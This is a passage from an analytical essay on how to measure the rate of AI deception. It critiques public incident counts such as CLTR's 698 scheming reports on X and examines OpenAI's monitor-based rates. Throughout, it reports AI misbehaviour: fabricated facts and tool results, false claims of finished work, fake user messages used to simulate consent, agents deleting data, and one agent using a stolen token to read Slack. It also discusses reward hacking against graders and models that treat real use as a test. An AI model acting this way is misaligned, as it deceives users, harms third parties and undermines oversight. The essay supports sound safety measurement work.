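Dividing the count by the number of people who use the system corrects for popularity, since a chatbot with 100 times as many users should get more complaints even if it's no worse. But the result is a rate of reports, which still depends on d, s and c. In the earlier example, dividing 700 reports by 10 billion interactions gives 7 per 100 million, which is consistent with a deception rate of either 1 in 100 or 1 in a million.

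A rate also depends on the choice of denominator. According to the National Academies' *An Assessment of NASA's National Aviation Operations Monitoring Service* (2009), aviation safety statistics have typically used departures, passengers or flight hours. For AI systems, there are at least as many choices, including users, conversations, messages and tasks.

Suppose a chatbot has 100 million users who each hold ten conversations a month, and it attracts 100 reports. A coding agent has 10 million users who each give it 500 tasks a month, and it attracts 50 reports. The coding agent has five times as many reports per user as the chatbot, but a tenth as many per conversation or task. Both comparisons are correct, so a company could choose whichever made its product look better.

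The best denominator for a rate of false claims of finished work is the number of times an agent described its work to a user, not the number of users. Companies could get this number from their logs, but outsiders can't derive it from a published figure for monthly users.

### Asking users directly

A survey that asks randomly chosen users whether an AI system has deceived them avoids some of the problems with volunteered reports, because it doesn't depend on who chose to post or which posts a collector found. Researchers can also ask how much each person uses the system, which helps them estimate the denominator of the rate.

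In the late 1990s, NASA began developing a survey, the National Aviation Operations Monitoring Service, to get numbers that voluntary reports couldn't provide. The NASA Office of Inspector General describes the aim as measuring aviation safety quantitatively, assessing trends and identifying what drove them. An early field trial collected 630 responses from airline pilots, and the full survey of pilots ran for about four years.

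The National Academies found that substantial fractions of the non-zero event counts pilots reported were implausibly large, as were many of the figures for flights and hours flown. Many pilots had apparently rounded their answers, as people do when they can't remember exactly. General Aviation News (2009) reported that the sample also included too many pilots of wide-body aircraft and too few pilots of small ones, and that the committee concluded nobody should use the data to measure rates or trends.

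When an event is rare, a few false answers can greatly distort its estimated rate. Suppose 10,000 people answer a survey about AI deception, ten of them correctly report one event each, and one person with nothing to report types 100. The total rises from 10 to 110, and the estimated rate is 11 times too high.

Better design would have prevented some of these problems. The National Academies suggest that the survey could have asked pilots to check their logbooks. A survey of AI users could similarly ask them to check their chat history before answering. Researchers could also ask for the relevant conversation and judge for themselves whether it showed deception.

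But even a perfect survey of this kind would measure p × d, the rate of deceptions that users notice. If a chatbot deceives its users in 1% of conversations and they notice 2% of those deceptions, truthful and careful respondents will report a rate of 1 in 5,000 conversations. Unlike a surveyed pilot who has forgotten an incident, an AI user may never have known about the deception, so questions about past experience cannot reveal it.

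### Estimating the unseen from two lists

A cleverer repair, *capture-recapture*, uses the overlap between two incomplete lists to estimate how many cases are on neither. To estimate the number of fish in a lake, for example, biologists catch 100, mark them and put them back. Later they catch another 100 and find that ten have marks. The second catch therefore contained a tenth of the marked fish. If it also contained a tenth of all the fish, the lake holds about 1,000.

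Lists of AI incidents could work the same way. Suppose one research group has found 200 deceptions on X, another has found 150 on Reddit, and 30 deceptions appear on both lists. The Reddit list contains 30 of the 200 deceptions on the X list, or 15%. If it also contains 15% of all deceptions, there were 150 ÷ 0.15 = 1,000 in total. The two lists together contain 320 different deceptions, so 680 are on neither.

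This can account for missing cases without a guess about d, s or c, but only if events on one list are no more likely than other events to appear on the second. Famous cases break that assumption, since a story that goes viral on X will soon reach Reddit.

Suppose there were 1,000 events and 50 became famous enough to appear on both lists. Of the other 950, the X list also contains 150 and the Reddit list 100, chosen independently. About 16 of these will appear on both lists by chance, so the overlap is about 66. The estimate is then 200 × 150 ÷ 66, or about 455 events, less than half the true number. The two groups would see a large overlap and conclude that they had found most of the events.

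The same calculation can also overestimate the number of events. If one list comes from English-speaking programmers and the other from Japanese app reviews, they might share only three events, and the estimate would be 10,000.

False reports also distort the estimate. If each group adds 100 false reports that the other doesn't have, the lists grow to 300 and 250 while the overlap stays at 30, so the estimate rises from 1,000 to 2,500. If both groups accept the same faked screenshot, they add a false event to the overlap.

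Statisticians can use three or more lists to model some of the ways the lists depend on one another. That may help with famous cases, but it can't help with events that had no chance of appearing on any list. Suppose the AI systems also told 9,000 lies that their users had no way of noticing. The lists and their overlap would stay the same, so the estimate would still be 1,000 when the true number was 10,000.

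Capture-recapture therefore estimates, at best, how many events people could have noticed and made public. Converting that estimate into a rate would still require N.

### Measuring the missing share

The remaining option is to find out what share of events ends up in the collection and then scale up the count. Researchers could estimate this share for polio and intussusception only because they had separate evidence of how many cases had occurred.

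A company might read a random sample of its logs and estimate that its coding agent made 50,000 deceptive claims of finished work in a month. If a public collection contains 25 genuine reports of these claims, then one claim in 2,000 was reported there. But the company could calculate that fraction only because it had already estimated the rate from its logs, so the reports added nothing to its estimate for that month.

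The company might hope to reuse the figure later, when it has reports but no new sample. If the collection contains 50 genuine reports the following month, multiplying by 2,000 gives 100,000 events. That would be right if the share of events reported to the collection had stayed the same. But if a viral story had made users twice as likely to post, there could have been 50,000 events again. The multiplier would also be useless for other kinds of deception, just as the polio figure is useless for sore arms. If almost nobody notices a certain kind, there might be no reports to multiply.

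## A case study: 698 incidents reported on X and their fivefold rise

The posts about the unsaved files and about Grok's invented review queues come from a study by Shaffer Shane and colleagues at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a London think tank. The UK government's AI Security Institute funded the work. The study found 698 "scheming-related incidents" on X between 12 October 2025 and 12 March 2026, with almost five times as many in the final month as in the first. The total is a count of reports, so it doesn't give a rate. The rise is harder to dismiss, because a change over time can be informative even when the total isn't.

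### From 3.4 million posts to 698 incidents

The study began with a keyword search for posts that mentioned AI, contained either a term related to scheming or an expression of shock, and included an image or a link to a chatbot conversation. The scheming terms were mostly variations on 175 base terms, such as "deceive", "sneaky", "rogue" and "own agenda". The expressions of shock included "holy crap", "terrifying" and "Skynet". The search returned 3,391,950 posts.

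This search favours striking cases by design. Suppose two users catch the same agent in the same false claim, and both attach a screenshot. One writes, "Holy crap, Claude just lied to me", which matches on two counts. The other writes, "Claude said it ran the tests, but the log shows it didn't", which contains none of the base terms or reactions, so the search would probably miss it. The search also excludes any post without an image or a link, whatever its wording. Calm posts can still match, because some of the terms are ordinary words such as "problem" and "mess", but shocked users have more ways to match. The researchers probably couldn't have avoided this entirely, since nobody can read every post about AI on X.

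A cheap language model then screened the posts. The researchers told it that including a borderline post was far better than missing a relevant one, and it passed 183,420 posts, or 5.4%. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, read each of these along with its images and scored the strength of the evidence from 0 to 9. This time the researchers asked for caution, telling the model to choose the lower score when it was unsure between two, treat doubtful cases as ordinary errors, and give 0 to any post without a transcript. It didn't always comply, since one accepted incident rests on an email exchange with no transcript. The model gave 895 posts a score of 5 or more, about one in 200 of those it scored.

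These cautious rules exclude many false reports, but they also exclude lies that look exactly like mistakes. Under the scoring guide, an apparent hallucination or ordinary error gets a 1 unless the post contains evidence that the falsehood served some goal.

Removing duplicates reduced the 895 posts to 698 incidents. Eight viral stories accounted for 155 of the posts, including the 112 about the agent that deleted a user's emails. The researchers first grouped posts with similar wording. They then merged groups that named the same product and the same kind of action within 60 days, if the texts were at least slightly alike. They also reviewed the groups of three or more posts.

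This method can err in both directions. The final count treats one group of five posts about the coding tool Replit as five incidents, although the descriptions suggest two main events. The first and third posts concerned the same database deletion, and the fourth and fifth concerned the same loss of a codebase. The second was a round-up of destructive acts by several companies' agents. The database deletion also appears to be one that Fortune reported in July 2025, about three months before the study period began.

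On the other hand, if several users lost data to Claude in the same few weeks, their reports could be counted as a single incident. This error would probably be most common in the busiest months, so it could make the rise look smaller than it was.

### What the incidents are

Many of the 698 incidents may not involve deception. The study defines scheming as behavior that is both covert and misaligned (against the intentions of the user or developer), but a post could qualify by showing either. The collection therefore includes a Google Antigravity agent that misread an instruction to clear a cache and erased a user's entire D: drive, and another agent that sent a stranger about $270,000 in cryptocurrency tokens when the stranger had asked for far less. The researchers accept that poor comprehension may explain several of the most harmful cases better than scheming does. Counting only the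 covert cases would come closer to measuring deception.

Most incidents also scored at the bottom of the accepted range:

| Score | Incidents with this score | Incidents with this score or higher |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 516 | 698 |
| 6 | 152 | 182 |
| 7 | 29 | 30 |
| 8 | 1 | 1 |
| 9 | 0 | 0 |

A 5 means that the post clearly shows behaviour that looks misaligned or covert, and that a mundane explanation is less plausible than a scheming-related one. But it also means that the evidence is partial, the behaviour is minor or the account's credibility is in some doubt. A 7 requires evidence strong enough to concern a sceptical expert. (The only 8 went to an agent that published an attack on a software maintainer who had rejected its code.)

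A cutoff of 6 would have given 182 incidents, and a cutoff of 7 would have given 30. A cutoff of 5 is reasonable for finding cases that deserve a closer look. But someone who hears that AI systems were caught scheming 698 times will probably imagine cases more like the 30 that meet a cutoff of 7.

### The check on 52 posts

To check the scoring, two expert reviewers scored 52 posts with the same guide, and the researchers compared the results with those of nine language models. They measured agreement with a weighted kappa, a statistic that equals 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Larger disagreements count more, so a gap of three points counts nine times as much as a gap of one. Agreement between the two reviewers was 0.70. Claude Opus 4.6's agreement with the human consensus was 0.77, the highest of the nine models, and it also gave the most consistent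 scores when it repeated the task.

This is decent evidence that the model applied the guide about as well as a person would. It's weaker evidence that the count is right, because the kappa covers the whole scale, while the count depends on whether each report scores 5 or higher. Suppose the human scores were spread evenly from 0 to 8, and a model always scored one point higher. Its kappa would be about 0.93, well above Claude's, but it would accept every report that the humans scored 4.

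The researchers also chose the 52 posts deliberately, rather than at random, to include examples of each behaviour as well as posts with none. That is reasonable for comparing models, but it means good examples are far more common in the set than among the 183,420 screened posts. A model that wrongly accepted 3 in every 1,000 posts would probably make no such mistake in a set of 52. Over 183,420 posts, it would make about 550, which is more than half of the 895.

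Agreement between the reviewers and the model also can't show that the posts were true, because they all saw the same text and images and a convincing fake could fool all of them. The researchers looked into the background of some cases, but the scoring exercise didn't involve contacting users or examining their machines. It also didn't test how many relevant posts the keyword search and the screening model had already discarded. Since the scorer was a Claude model, it would be useful to know whether it judged posts about Claude as strictly as posts about Gemini or Grok.

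### Why 0.38% is not a rate of scheming

Dividing the 698 incidents by the 183,420 posts gives 0.38%, or about one incident for every 260 posts. This isn't the share of conversations in which AI systems scheme, because the posts aren't a sample of conversations. The study's abstract makes the two easier to confuse by calling the posts "transcripts".

But these were posts that matched the search terms and that a model then flagged as suspicious. The pool left out most conversations that went well and all deceptions that nobody posted about. The percentage also depends on where the researchers set their filters. Dividing the 698 incidents by all 3,391,950 posts gives 0.02%, and dividing them by the 895 high-scoring posts gives 78%. If the screening model had passed half as many posts but kept all 895, the percentage would have doubled from 0.38% to 0.76% without any change in how AI systems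 behaved.

Shaffer Shane and colleagues avoid this mistake and write that their method can't provide a denominator. They do say the true rate is "almost certainly higher" than their data suggest, but the data don't suggest any particular rate.

### Whether the rise shows a change in the models

The study found 65 incidents in its first 32 days and 319 in its last 32, 4.9 times as many. According to statistical tests, the probability of such a large gap arising by chance is far less than one in a billion. The tests show that the number of accepted reports really rose, but not why.

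Incident reports can show how much deception has grown even when they can't show how common it is. If users noticed 2% of deceptions in both October and March, the 2% cancels out when a researcher divides one month's reports by the other's. The same is true of the share of cases that users post and the share that the researcher finds and accepts. The researcher doesn't need to know any of these figures, as long as they stay the same.

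To read the 4.9 as a change in how often AI systems misbehave, then, a reader has to assume that use, detection, posting and acceptance all stayed constant, and that false reports didn't become more common. Changes in just two of these could produce the whole rise, as in this example with invented numbers:

| | First month | Last month | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks given to agents | 100 million | 250 million | 2.5 times |
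| Rate of events | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | none |
| Events | 10,000 | 25,000 | 2.5 times |
| Share of events that reach the collection | 0.65% | 1.274% | 1.96 times |
| Incidents in the collection | 65 | 319 | 4.9 times |

In this scenario, the models stay the same, but people give agents 2.5 times as much work and become 1.96 times as likely to post about what goes wrong.

The true change could also be larger than the trend suggests, or in the opposite direction. If users had become half as likely to post, the 4.9-fold rise in reports would mean that the rate had risen almost tenfold, assuming nothing else had changed except the models. If use had instead grown tenfold, the same assumption would mean that the rate had roughly halved.

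Growth in use can also increase actual harm. If people gave agents 2.5 times as much work and the rate stayed the same, there really were 2.5 times as many events, and more people lost files or relied on false claims of finished work. A government preparing for accidents would want to know about this increase, even though it wouldn't show that the models had become more deceptive.

### What the two benchmarks control for

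Shaffer Shane and colleagues anticipated part of this problem and compared the rise with two benchmarks, also taken from X. Posts that passed the screening rose 1.7-fold, from 31,159 to 53,449. Posts that mentioned AI with a negative reaction rose 1.3-fold, from 151,683 to 192,479. The share of screened posts that became incidents therefore almost tripled. When the researchers controlled for both benchmarks in a regression, growth in incidents was still significant, but their coefficients imply that the controls lowered the estimated growth from about 47% a month to about 27%.

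These comparisons make it less likely that the rise came from growth in X's users alone, or from people complaining more about AI in general, since either should have raised all three numbers by similar amounts. The first benchmark may even be too strict. Real misbehaviour leads to suspicious posts, so dividing by suspicious posts removes some of the effect the researchers wanted to measure.

But neither benchmark controls for a shift from chatbots to agents. An agent that deletes a folder often leaves a command log that the user can screenshot, and such evidence can get a score of 5. An odd statement from a chatbot is much easier to dismiss as a mistake.

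Suppose that in both the first and last months, 0.1% of suspicious posts about chatbots and 3.5% of those about agents score 5 or more and so count as incidents. If the first month has 30,000 suspicious posts about chatbots and 1,000 about agents, it has 30 + 35 = 65 incidents. If the last month has 45,600 and 7,800, it has about 46 + 273 = 319. Suspicious posts have then risen 1.7 times and incidents 4.9 times, as in the study. Each kind of post is as likely to qualify as before, but incidents rise faster than suspicious posts because the share about agents grows from 3% to 15%.

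These numbers are invented too, but the product releases the researchers list make some such shift likely. Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenClaw, an open-source framework for running agents, came out in November 2025. GPT-5.2-Codex followed in December, and GPT-5.3-Codex and Claude Opus 4.6 in February. Claude Opus 4.6 came with a feature for running teams of agents. Few of these tools can have had many users during the study's first month, which ended on 12 November. OpenClaw agents caused both the highest-scoring incident and the most widely shared one, the deleted emails.

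The search terms include "OpenClaw" and "Moltbook", and hardly anyone could have used those names in the first month. This probably had a small effect, because most posts about either would also have mentioned AI.

Users may also have become better at documenting what they saw. After other people's screenshots of misbehaving agents went viral, someone who would once have posted a vague complaint might have included the command log. That would raise the proportion of suspicious posts with good evidence, which is what the study observed. Shaffer Shane and colleagues mention as a possible explanation that users were reporting more high-quality evidence.

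The scoring itself was probably consistent over time. Claude Opus 4.6 didn't exist in October, so it must have scored the early posts months after people wrote them, presumably with the same prompt it used for the later ones.

A more informative test would track the number of reports per task for a single model. If that rate had risen for Claude Opus 4.5 between December and February, and Anthropic hadn't altered the model in the meantime, the cause would have to be the users, their tasks or the software around the model. A similar rise across all models would then be weak evidence that newer ones were worse. But this test would need usage figures from the companies.

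### The researchers' caveats and their case for monitoring

Shaffer Shane and colleagues acknowledge most of these limitations. They write that more capable models, wider use of agents, changes in reporting and changes in the models' propensities could each plausibly explain the rise, and that their method can't "reliably track changes in propensity over time". They also warn that X has a disproportionate number of technology professionals and AI enthusiasts, and that their sample probably over-represents behaviour dramatic enough to make someone post.

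Their wording isn't always so careful. In the abstract, they describe a 4.9-fold increase in "monthly real-world incidents" without saying that these are reported incidents, and later write that scheming-related incidents "are increasing sharply". A journalist who read only those passages could understandably miss the caveats.

Their case for monitoring doesn't depend on knowing the rate. They found that the AI Incident Database contained only a small fraction of the incidents they had collected, and that such databases can take weeks or months to add a case. Posts on X can be available within minutes, and outsiders can collect them without an AI company's cooperation. The posts also describe ordinary use, which avoids the worry that a model behaved differently because it detected an artificial test.

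The reports can also suggest what to study next. In several posts, a model's visible reasoning treated a real conversation as a test. In others, coding assistants put code into live systems against explicit instructions. Researchers can try to reproduce both patterns in experiments, and companies can search for them in their logs.

Shaffer Shane and colleagues compare their method with near-miss reporting in aviation and with the UK's Yellow Card scheme for medicines. The comparison is fair because a sudden cluster of reports can be a good reason to investigate, even though it isn't a rate. The researchers recommend checking transcripts against experiments, regulatory reports and developers' internal monitoring, which they say could establish how often specific behaviours occur.

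### The Observatory's later figures

CLTR has continued the work as the Loss of Control Observatory. *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026), an article on the Chinese portal Sina (新浪网), gives figures from a CLTR report of 28 August. The Observatory recorded 158 incidents in June and 306 in July, and had identified 1,664 by 9 August. In the 30 days to 7 August it recorded 338, or 11.3 a day, above the previous peak of 10.5 a day in March.

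So the count didn't keep climbing after March. June's total comes to about 5.3 incidents a day, half the March peak, while July's comes to 9.9. If the growth of 47% a month had continued, July would have had about 2,000 incidents. (Shaffer Shane and colleagues never predicted that it would continue.)

If the first rise proves that models were becoming more deceptive, then the fall must also prove that they improved in the spring, and the July rise that they got worse again. Models could have changed that way, since companies release new ones often, but public attention can change just as quickly. Știrile ProTV's *Creștere puternică a incidentelor în care inteligența artificială scapă de sub controlul*, a Romanian account of the Guardian's coverage, also reports that about 700 autonomous agents took part in a hacking campaign against the software repository Hugging Face in July. Such news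 could lead people to watch their own agents more closely and post about what they find.

The newer cases are as mixed as the older ones. In some, agents inserted fake user messages into a conversation to simulate consent, or imitated a user's writing style to give themselves an instruction to delete a source code directory. If those accounts are accurate, they look much like deception. Eastern Eye's *AI is lying, bypassing safeguards and ignoring instructions* (2026) describes another case, in which an OpenClaw agent removed someone from the waiting list for a popular gym class so that its user could have a place. The user apparently didn't know, but the main problem seems to be the harm to the person removed rather than any deception.

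### How news reports described the figures

News coverage often presented a rise in reports as a rise in the behaviour itself. In its article on the original study, Common Dreams wrote that chatbots were "increasingly going rogue" and that the trend had "exploded". Tech Jack Solutions, a technology site, cited the Guardian for the claim that the rate "grew five-fold" and called the finding "a measurement of what's happening in deployed systems right now". The incidents did come from deployed systems, but the fivefold rise was in the monthly number of accepted reports.

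The August figures could be misread in a subtler way. The News International's *AI loss of control incidents hit record high* (2026) announced the record in its headline and added that July's total was almost double June's. Both claims are correct, and the article does refer to "reported incidents". But the new record was only about 8% above the March peak. A reader who doesn't know that the count had halved in between could easily conclude that July's total was double the previous high.

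Some outlets reported the caveats. Eastern Eye wrote that deceptive and misaligned actions were becoming more common, but explained that the database misses incidents that nobody notices or reports. It added that software developers had posted most of this year's cases. Știrile ProTV said that the data were only partial.

People who compile incident collections can discourage this kind of misreading. In a roundup covering May to July 2026, the editor of the AI Incident Database warned readers not to treat a cluster of cases from Kosovo as a measure of how often harm occurred there. The cluster had grown partly because reports about the country's election prompted the editor to look more closely at local coverage.

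By contrast, the OECD's automated monitor logged news coverage of the Observatory's July count as an AI incident in its own right, titled *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026). It did so on the grounds that the article described "multiple realized harms". Any count of the monitor's 2026 entries will therefore include this one, although the event behind it was the publication of the Observatory's count.

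## Rates measured on samples of real conversations

Log-based measurement starts with a random sample of conversations from a company's logs. A person or a model grades each one. The estimated rate is the number of deceptive replies divided by the number graded. If 260 of 100,000 sampled replies are deceptive, the estimate is 0.26%, with chance variation of only about 0.03 percentage points either way.

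Sampling removes most of the unknowns that make a count of public reports hard to interpret. A reply can enter the sample whether or not the user noticed anything, posted about it or used words that a search would find. Researchers also know the denominator because they choose the sample size.

But graders make mistakes. They miss some deceptive replies and wrongly flag some honest ones, so the share they flag isn't quite the rate:

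q = p × r + (1 − p) × f

- q is the share of sampled replies that the grader flags.
- p is the true rate of deception in the sample.
- r is the grader's *recall*, the share of deceptive replies that it flags.
- f is the grader's false-positive rate, the share of other replies that it flags.

The grader's missed cases resemble the events that users fail to notice, and its wrong flags resemble false reports. However, a researcher can estimate r and f by giving the grader conversations that people have already labelled. The grader also misses a much smaller share of cases. It might miss one deceptive reply in six, while a public collection might capture only one in several thousand.

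### OpenAI's measurements of GPT-5.4

Before a new model's release, Williams and colleagues tried to forecast how often it would misbehave. To test their forecasts, they measured how often it misbehaved after release, and they published the results for GPT-5.4 by category.

The study covered about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with four models (GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4) from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 came from two weeks in March, soon after GPT-5.4's release. It included only the "Thinking" versions of these models, which write out a reasoning trace before they answer. GPT-5 Thinking graded the last reply in each conversation against a written definition of each kind of misbehaviour. For the categories related to honesty, it could read the reasoning trace as well as the reply.

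The paper tracks 20 categories, of which more than half concern disallowed content such as harassment. These eight are the ones closest to deception, with rates per 100,000 replies:

| Category | What the grader looks for | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated facts | Presenting information as true when the reasoning trace indicates that it isn't | 267.7 | 322.3 |
| Misrepresenting work completion | Claiming to have finished a task or answered a question without having done so | 256.0 | 259.1 |
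| Concealing uncertainty | Making uncertain or incomplete information look certain or complete | 244.0 | 246.8 |
| Lying about tools | Misstating what a tool returned, or inventing a result and crediting it to a tool | 65.0 | 206.8 |
| Calculator hacking | Doing sums in the browser tool while behaving as if it had searched the web | 11.0 | 35.2 |
| Claiming real-world experiences | Claiming first-hand experiences, possessions or contacts in the physical world | 49.0 | 34.5 |
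| Confirmation hacking | Asking for needless confirmation or clarification instead of doing the task | 45.0 | 17.6 |
| Claiming background work | Telling the user that work is going on in the background when it isn't | 16.0 | 8.3 |

GPT-5.4's eight rates add up to about 1,131 per 100,000, or 1.1%. Some replies may have received more than one label, so the share with at least one of these problems is between 0.32% (the rate for fabricated facts) and 1.1%. At these rates, a person who gets 20 replies a day would see a fabricated fact about once every two weeks and a false claim of background work less than once a year.

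### Which of these behaviours are deception

The labels describe what the model did, but deception also depends on why. Fabricated facts come closest to lies, because the grader has to find some sign in the reasoning trace that the model represented the information as false. The grader doesn't have to find that the model wanted the user to believe the information, though that's often a fair guess when the user has asked a factual question.

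Misrepresented work, invented tool results and imaginary background work are all falsehoods, but any of them could be a mistake. For example, the definition of "lying about tools" covers a model that misreads a search result as well as one that makes the result up.

A model can mislead a user by hiding its uncertainty, even if everything it says is true. For example, if it guesses a date, gives it without a caveat and happens to be right, the user is wrong only about how reliable the answer was.

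Training may maintain these habits because they convince people. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) explains that models may learn to be overconfident or to "trick" fallible graders because successful attempts earn a high reward. Behaviour that arises this way is deception. But a transcript does not show a model's training history, so nobody knows how many of the flagged replies arose this way.

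The case for calling claims of real-world experience deceptive is weaker. A chatbot that recommends a restaurant where it "had a lovely meal" may just be imitating the reviews it learned from. Confirmation hacking probably doesn't belong on the list, since a needless question wastes the user's time without giving them a false belief. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) nonetheless counts it among "deceptive behaviors". A total can therefore depend on the developer's definition, though leaving out confirmation hacking lowers this one only slightly, from 1,131 to 1,113 per 100,000.

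### How the sample compares with what goes viral

The four most common categories account for about 92% of the labels in the table, and most of these replies would be too dull to share as screenshots. A million replies at GPT-5.4's rate would contain about 2,600 false claims that work was finished. By comparison, the study of posts on X found 698 incidents of all kinds, across all developers, in five months.

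The comparison with posts on X is not entirely fair, because many of the most dramatic posts involved agents that could delete files or send emails. The sample left out Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and none of the 20 categories covers destructive acts, so some incidents of this kind are missing by design.

The researchers also ran an audit for kinds of misbehaviour that weren't on their list, and found none. If the audit was as sensitive as they assumed, GPT-5.4 is unlikely to have had a new kind of misbehaviour that occurred more often than about once in 35,000 replies. The dull mix of misbehaviour they found therefore seems roughly accurate for ordinary ChatGPT conversations.

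### The threefold rise in false statements about tools

The rate of lying about tools rose about 3.2-fold, from 65.0 per 100,000 with GPT-5.2 to 206.8 with GPT-5.4. Unlike a rise in public reports, this increase can't come from heavier use or a greater willingness to post.

A change in what people asked for could still explain it, for example if GPT-5.4's users gave it more work that needed tools. The forecast makes that less likely. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 answer requests that people had made to GPT-5.2, and the rate was still 198.2 per 100,000, close to what the team later measured in real use. Most of the rise seems to come from the model. (The simulated tools didn't behave exactly like the real ones, so part of the agreement could be luck.)

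Smaller changes deserve less confidence, and a rise from 244.0 to 246.8 for concealed uncertainty means very little. Rates often drifted more from week to week while a single model was in use than they changed between one model and the next. OpenAI adjusts the instructions that accompany a model after release, which could explain some of the drift.

If users always detected and reported the same share of false statements about tools, complaints should have tripled along with the statements. The original study of posts on X can't show whether they did, because its data collection ended on 12 March 2026, the day the GPT-5.4 sample began. The Loss of Control Observatory's later count can't show this either, because it combines many companies' products and many kinds of incident. A comparison would need monthly counts of complaints about this behaviour alone and of ChatGPT's replies.

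### How well the forecasts did

A forecast made before release would be more useful to a developer than a measurement made afterwards, because the developer could still fix the model. But a forecast is less reliable, so readers should distinguish between the two when they see a rate in a company's report.

OpenAI gives the typical forecast error as a factor of 1.5, so a true rate of 10 per 100,000 might be forecast as 15 or about 7. Some errors were much larger. The forecast for calculator hacking was 1.7 per 100,000, a large fall from GPT-5.2's 11.0, but the measured rate rose to 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. The forecast for fabricated facts was 127.2, less than half of GPT-5.2's rate, but the measured rate rose to 322.3.

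To find the cause of the errors, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 rewrite replies in its own conversations, which removes any difference in users' requests. The largest errors mostly remained, so they came from the simulation and not from a change in what users asked. The researchers estimate that the worst error would have been about 2.5-fold with a perfect simulation.

They also compared their forecasts with the simple assumption that GPT-5.4 would behave exactly like GPT-5.2. The simulation was closer to the actual rate in 11 of the 20 categories, but overall it did no better. It helped mainly where behaviour had changed a lot. It was closer in eight of the 11 categories where the rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5.

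### The earlier figures for o3 and GPT-5

In August 2025, OpenAI published broader rates of deception, which it defined as a reply that misrepresents the model's internal reasoning or the actions it took. A monitor read the reasoning traces in a large set of conversations representative of real use. It flagged deception in about 4.8% of replies from o3, an older reasoning model, and 2.1% of replies from a near-final version of GPT-5 Thinking.

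The company tested the monitor on a separate set of deceptive and non-deceptive conversations. Its *precision*, the share of its flags that were correct, was 81%, and its recall was 84%. These two numbers allow a correction. Of 100,000 GPT-5 replies, the monitor would flag 2,100. If 81% of those flags are correct, it has found 1,701 deceptive replies. If those are 84% of all the deceptive replies, the total is 1,701 ÷ 0.84, or 2,025. In general:

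corrected rate = flagged share × precision ÷ recall

This gives about 2.0% for GPT-5 Thinking (2.1% × 0.81 ÷ 0.84) and about 4.6% for o3. The correction is small because the 399 false alarms nearly cancel out the 324 missed cases.

However, the correction works only if the monitor was as precise on real conversations as on the test set, and precision depends on how common deception is. If half of the test conversations were deceptive, the monitor would have had to wrongly flag about 20% of the honest ones to score 81% and 84%. It can't have wrongly flagged honest real conversations at that rate, because it flagged only 2.1% of all real conversations. So either the test set contained few deceptive conversations, or its honest ones were unusually hard to judge.

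This matters because when most replies are honest, a small change in the false-positive rate greatly changes the implied true rate. With recall at 84% and 2.1% of replies flagged, a false-positive rate of 0.4% implies a true rate of 2.0%. A false-positive rate of 1% implies a true rate of 1.3%, and one of 2% implies only 0.1%. The rarest categories in the GPT-5.4 table are even more sensitive to false positives. If a grader wrongly flagged one honest reply in 10,000, a behaviour that never happened would appear at a rate of 10 per 100,000, above the 8.3 reported for claims of background work.

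A company with the logs could fix this fairly easily by having people read a few hundred of the flagged replies from the real sample and measure the monitor's precision directly. Checking recall takes more reading because the missed cases are scattered among the unflagged replies. If the corrected figures for GPT-5 are right, a reader would need to read about 3,000 unflagged replies to find ten that the monitor missed.

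### Why 2.1% and 1.1% do not show an improvement

OpenAI measured different things in the two sets of figures, so comparing them doesn't show that deception in ChatGPT roughly halved between GPT-5 and GPT-5.4.

The earlier monitor applied one broad definition and then sorted the results into types. The later graders used separate definitions, some of which cover behaviour that the first definition might exclude, such as asking needless questions. The earlier types also included a model's decision not to cite sources when its instructions required citations, though OpenAI noted that many of these cases had nothing relevant to cite. Adding or removing a type like that could change the total even if the model stayed the same. The samples and grading instructions also differed.

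Comparisons within each set are safer. The same monitor judged o3 and GPT-5 Thinking, so the drop from 4.8% to 2.1% is decent evidence that GPT-5 Thinking was less deceptive than o3 under that definition.

Tests designed to provoke deception produced far higher rates than the representative sample. In one such test, OpenAI asked models questions about images after removing the images. o3 gave a deceptive answer 87% of the time and GPT-5 Thinking 9%. When the browsing tool didn't work, the rates were 61% and 11%, and on coding tasks with an insurmountable obstacle they were 47% and 17%. These tests show which model handles such obstacles better, but users don't usually face them.

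A sample drawn from complaints has the same problem. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a test that uses conversations in which people had flagged factual errors. The company expects the error rates in this test to be much higher than those in ordinary use and warns against reading them as production rates. Even excellent grading would not remove this bias, because the conversations, though real, were selected for their flagged errors.

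### Newer rates for coding agents

OpenAI's newest figures cover some of the agent work that the ChatGPT sample left out. In September 2026 the company ran a simulation of GPT-6 Astra on 54,218 coding tasks that its employees had given to Codex. Astra and the older GPT-5.6 Sol each produced a new final turn for every task. Another model supplied the tool responses, so neither Astra nor Sol could damage a live system. A monitor then read the reasoning trace and rated any misbehaviour from 1 to 4.

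OpenAI reports minor misbehaviour (a rating of 1 or 2) in 13.62% of Astra's tasks and 19.46% of Sol's. Astra received 34 ratings of 3 or more (0.063%) and Sol received 73 (0.135%). A 3 means a reasonable user probably wouldn't expect the behaviour and would strongly object to it. The monitor gave no 4s, the rating for actions that form part of a wider misaligned plan.

These rates cover all misbehaviour, not just deception. OpenAI gives overstated confidence and exaggerated success as typical examples of minor cases. The four serious cases it describes all involve access and permissions. In one, Astra was investigating duplicate notifications when it took a secret token from a running service and used it to read Slack messages. So deception in coding work, as in chat, seems to consist largely of overclaiming, while the most alarming behaviour is often something other than deception.

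The 13.62% figure is not comparable with the 1.1% for ChatGPT, so the two don't show that agents are twelve times as deceptive as chatbots. A single turn in a coding task can involve hundreds of steps, which gives many more chances for something to go wrong. The newer monitor also looked for many kinds of fault besides deception.

Even successive reports on coding agents are hard to compare. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) gives a rate of 0.01% for ratings of 3 for both GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. The 0.135% for GPT-5.6 Sol is more than 13 times as high. Some of that gap may be real, since OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 was more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what users intended in coding tasks. But OpenAI also increased the number of categories it tracks from six to 11, and the tasks were different.

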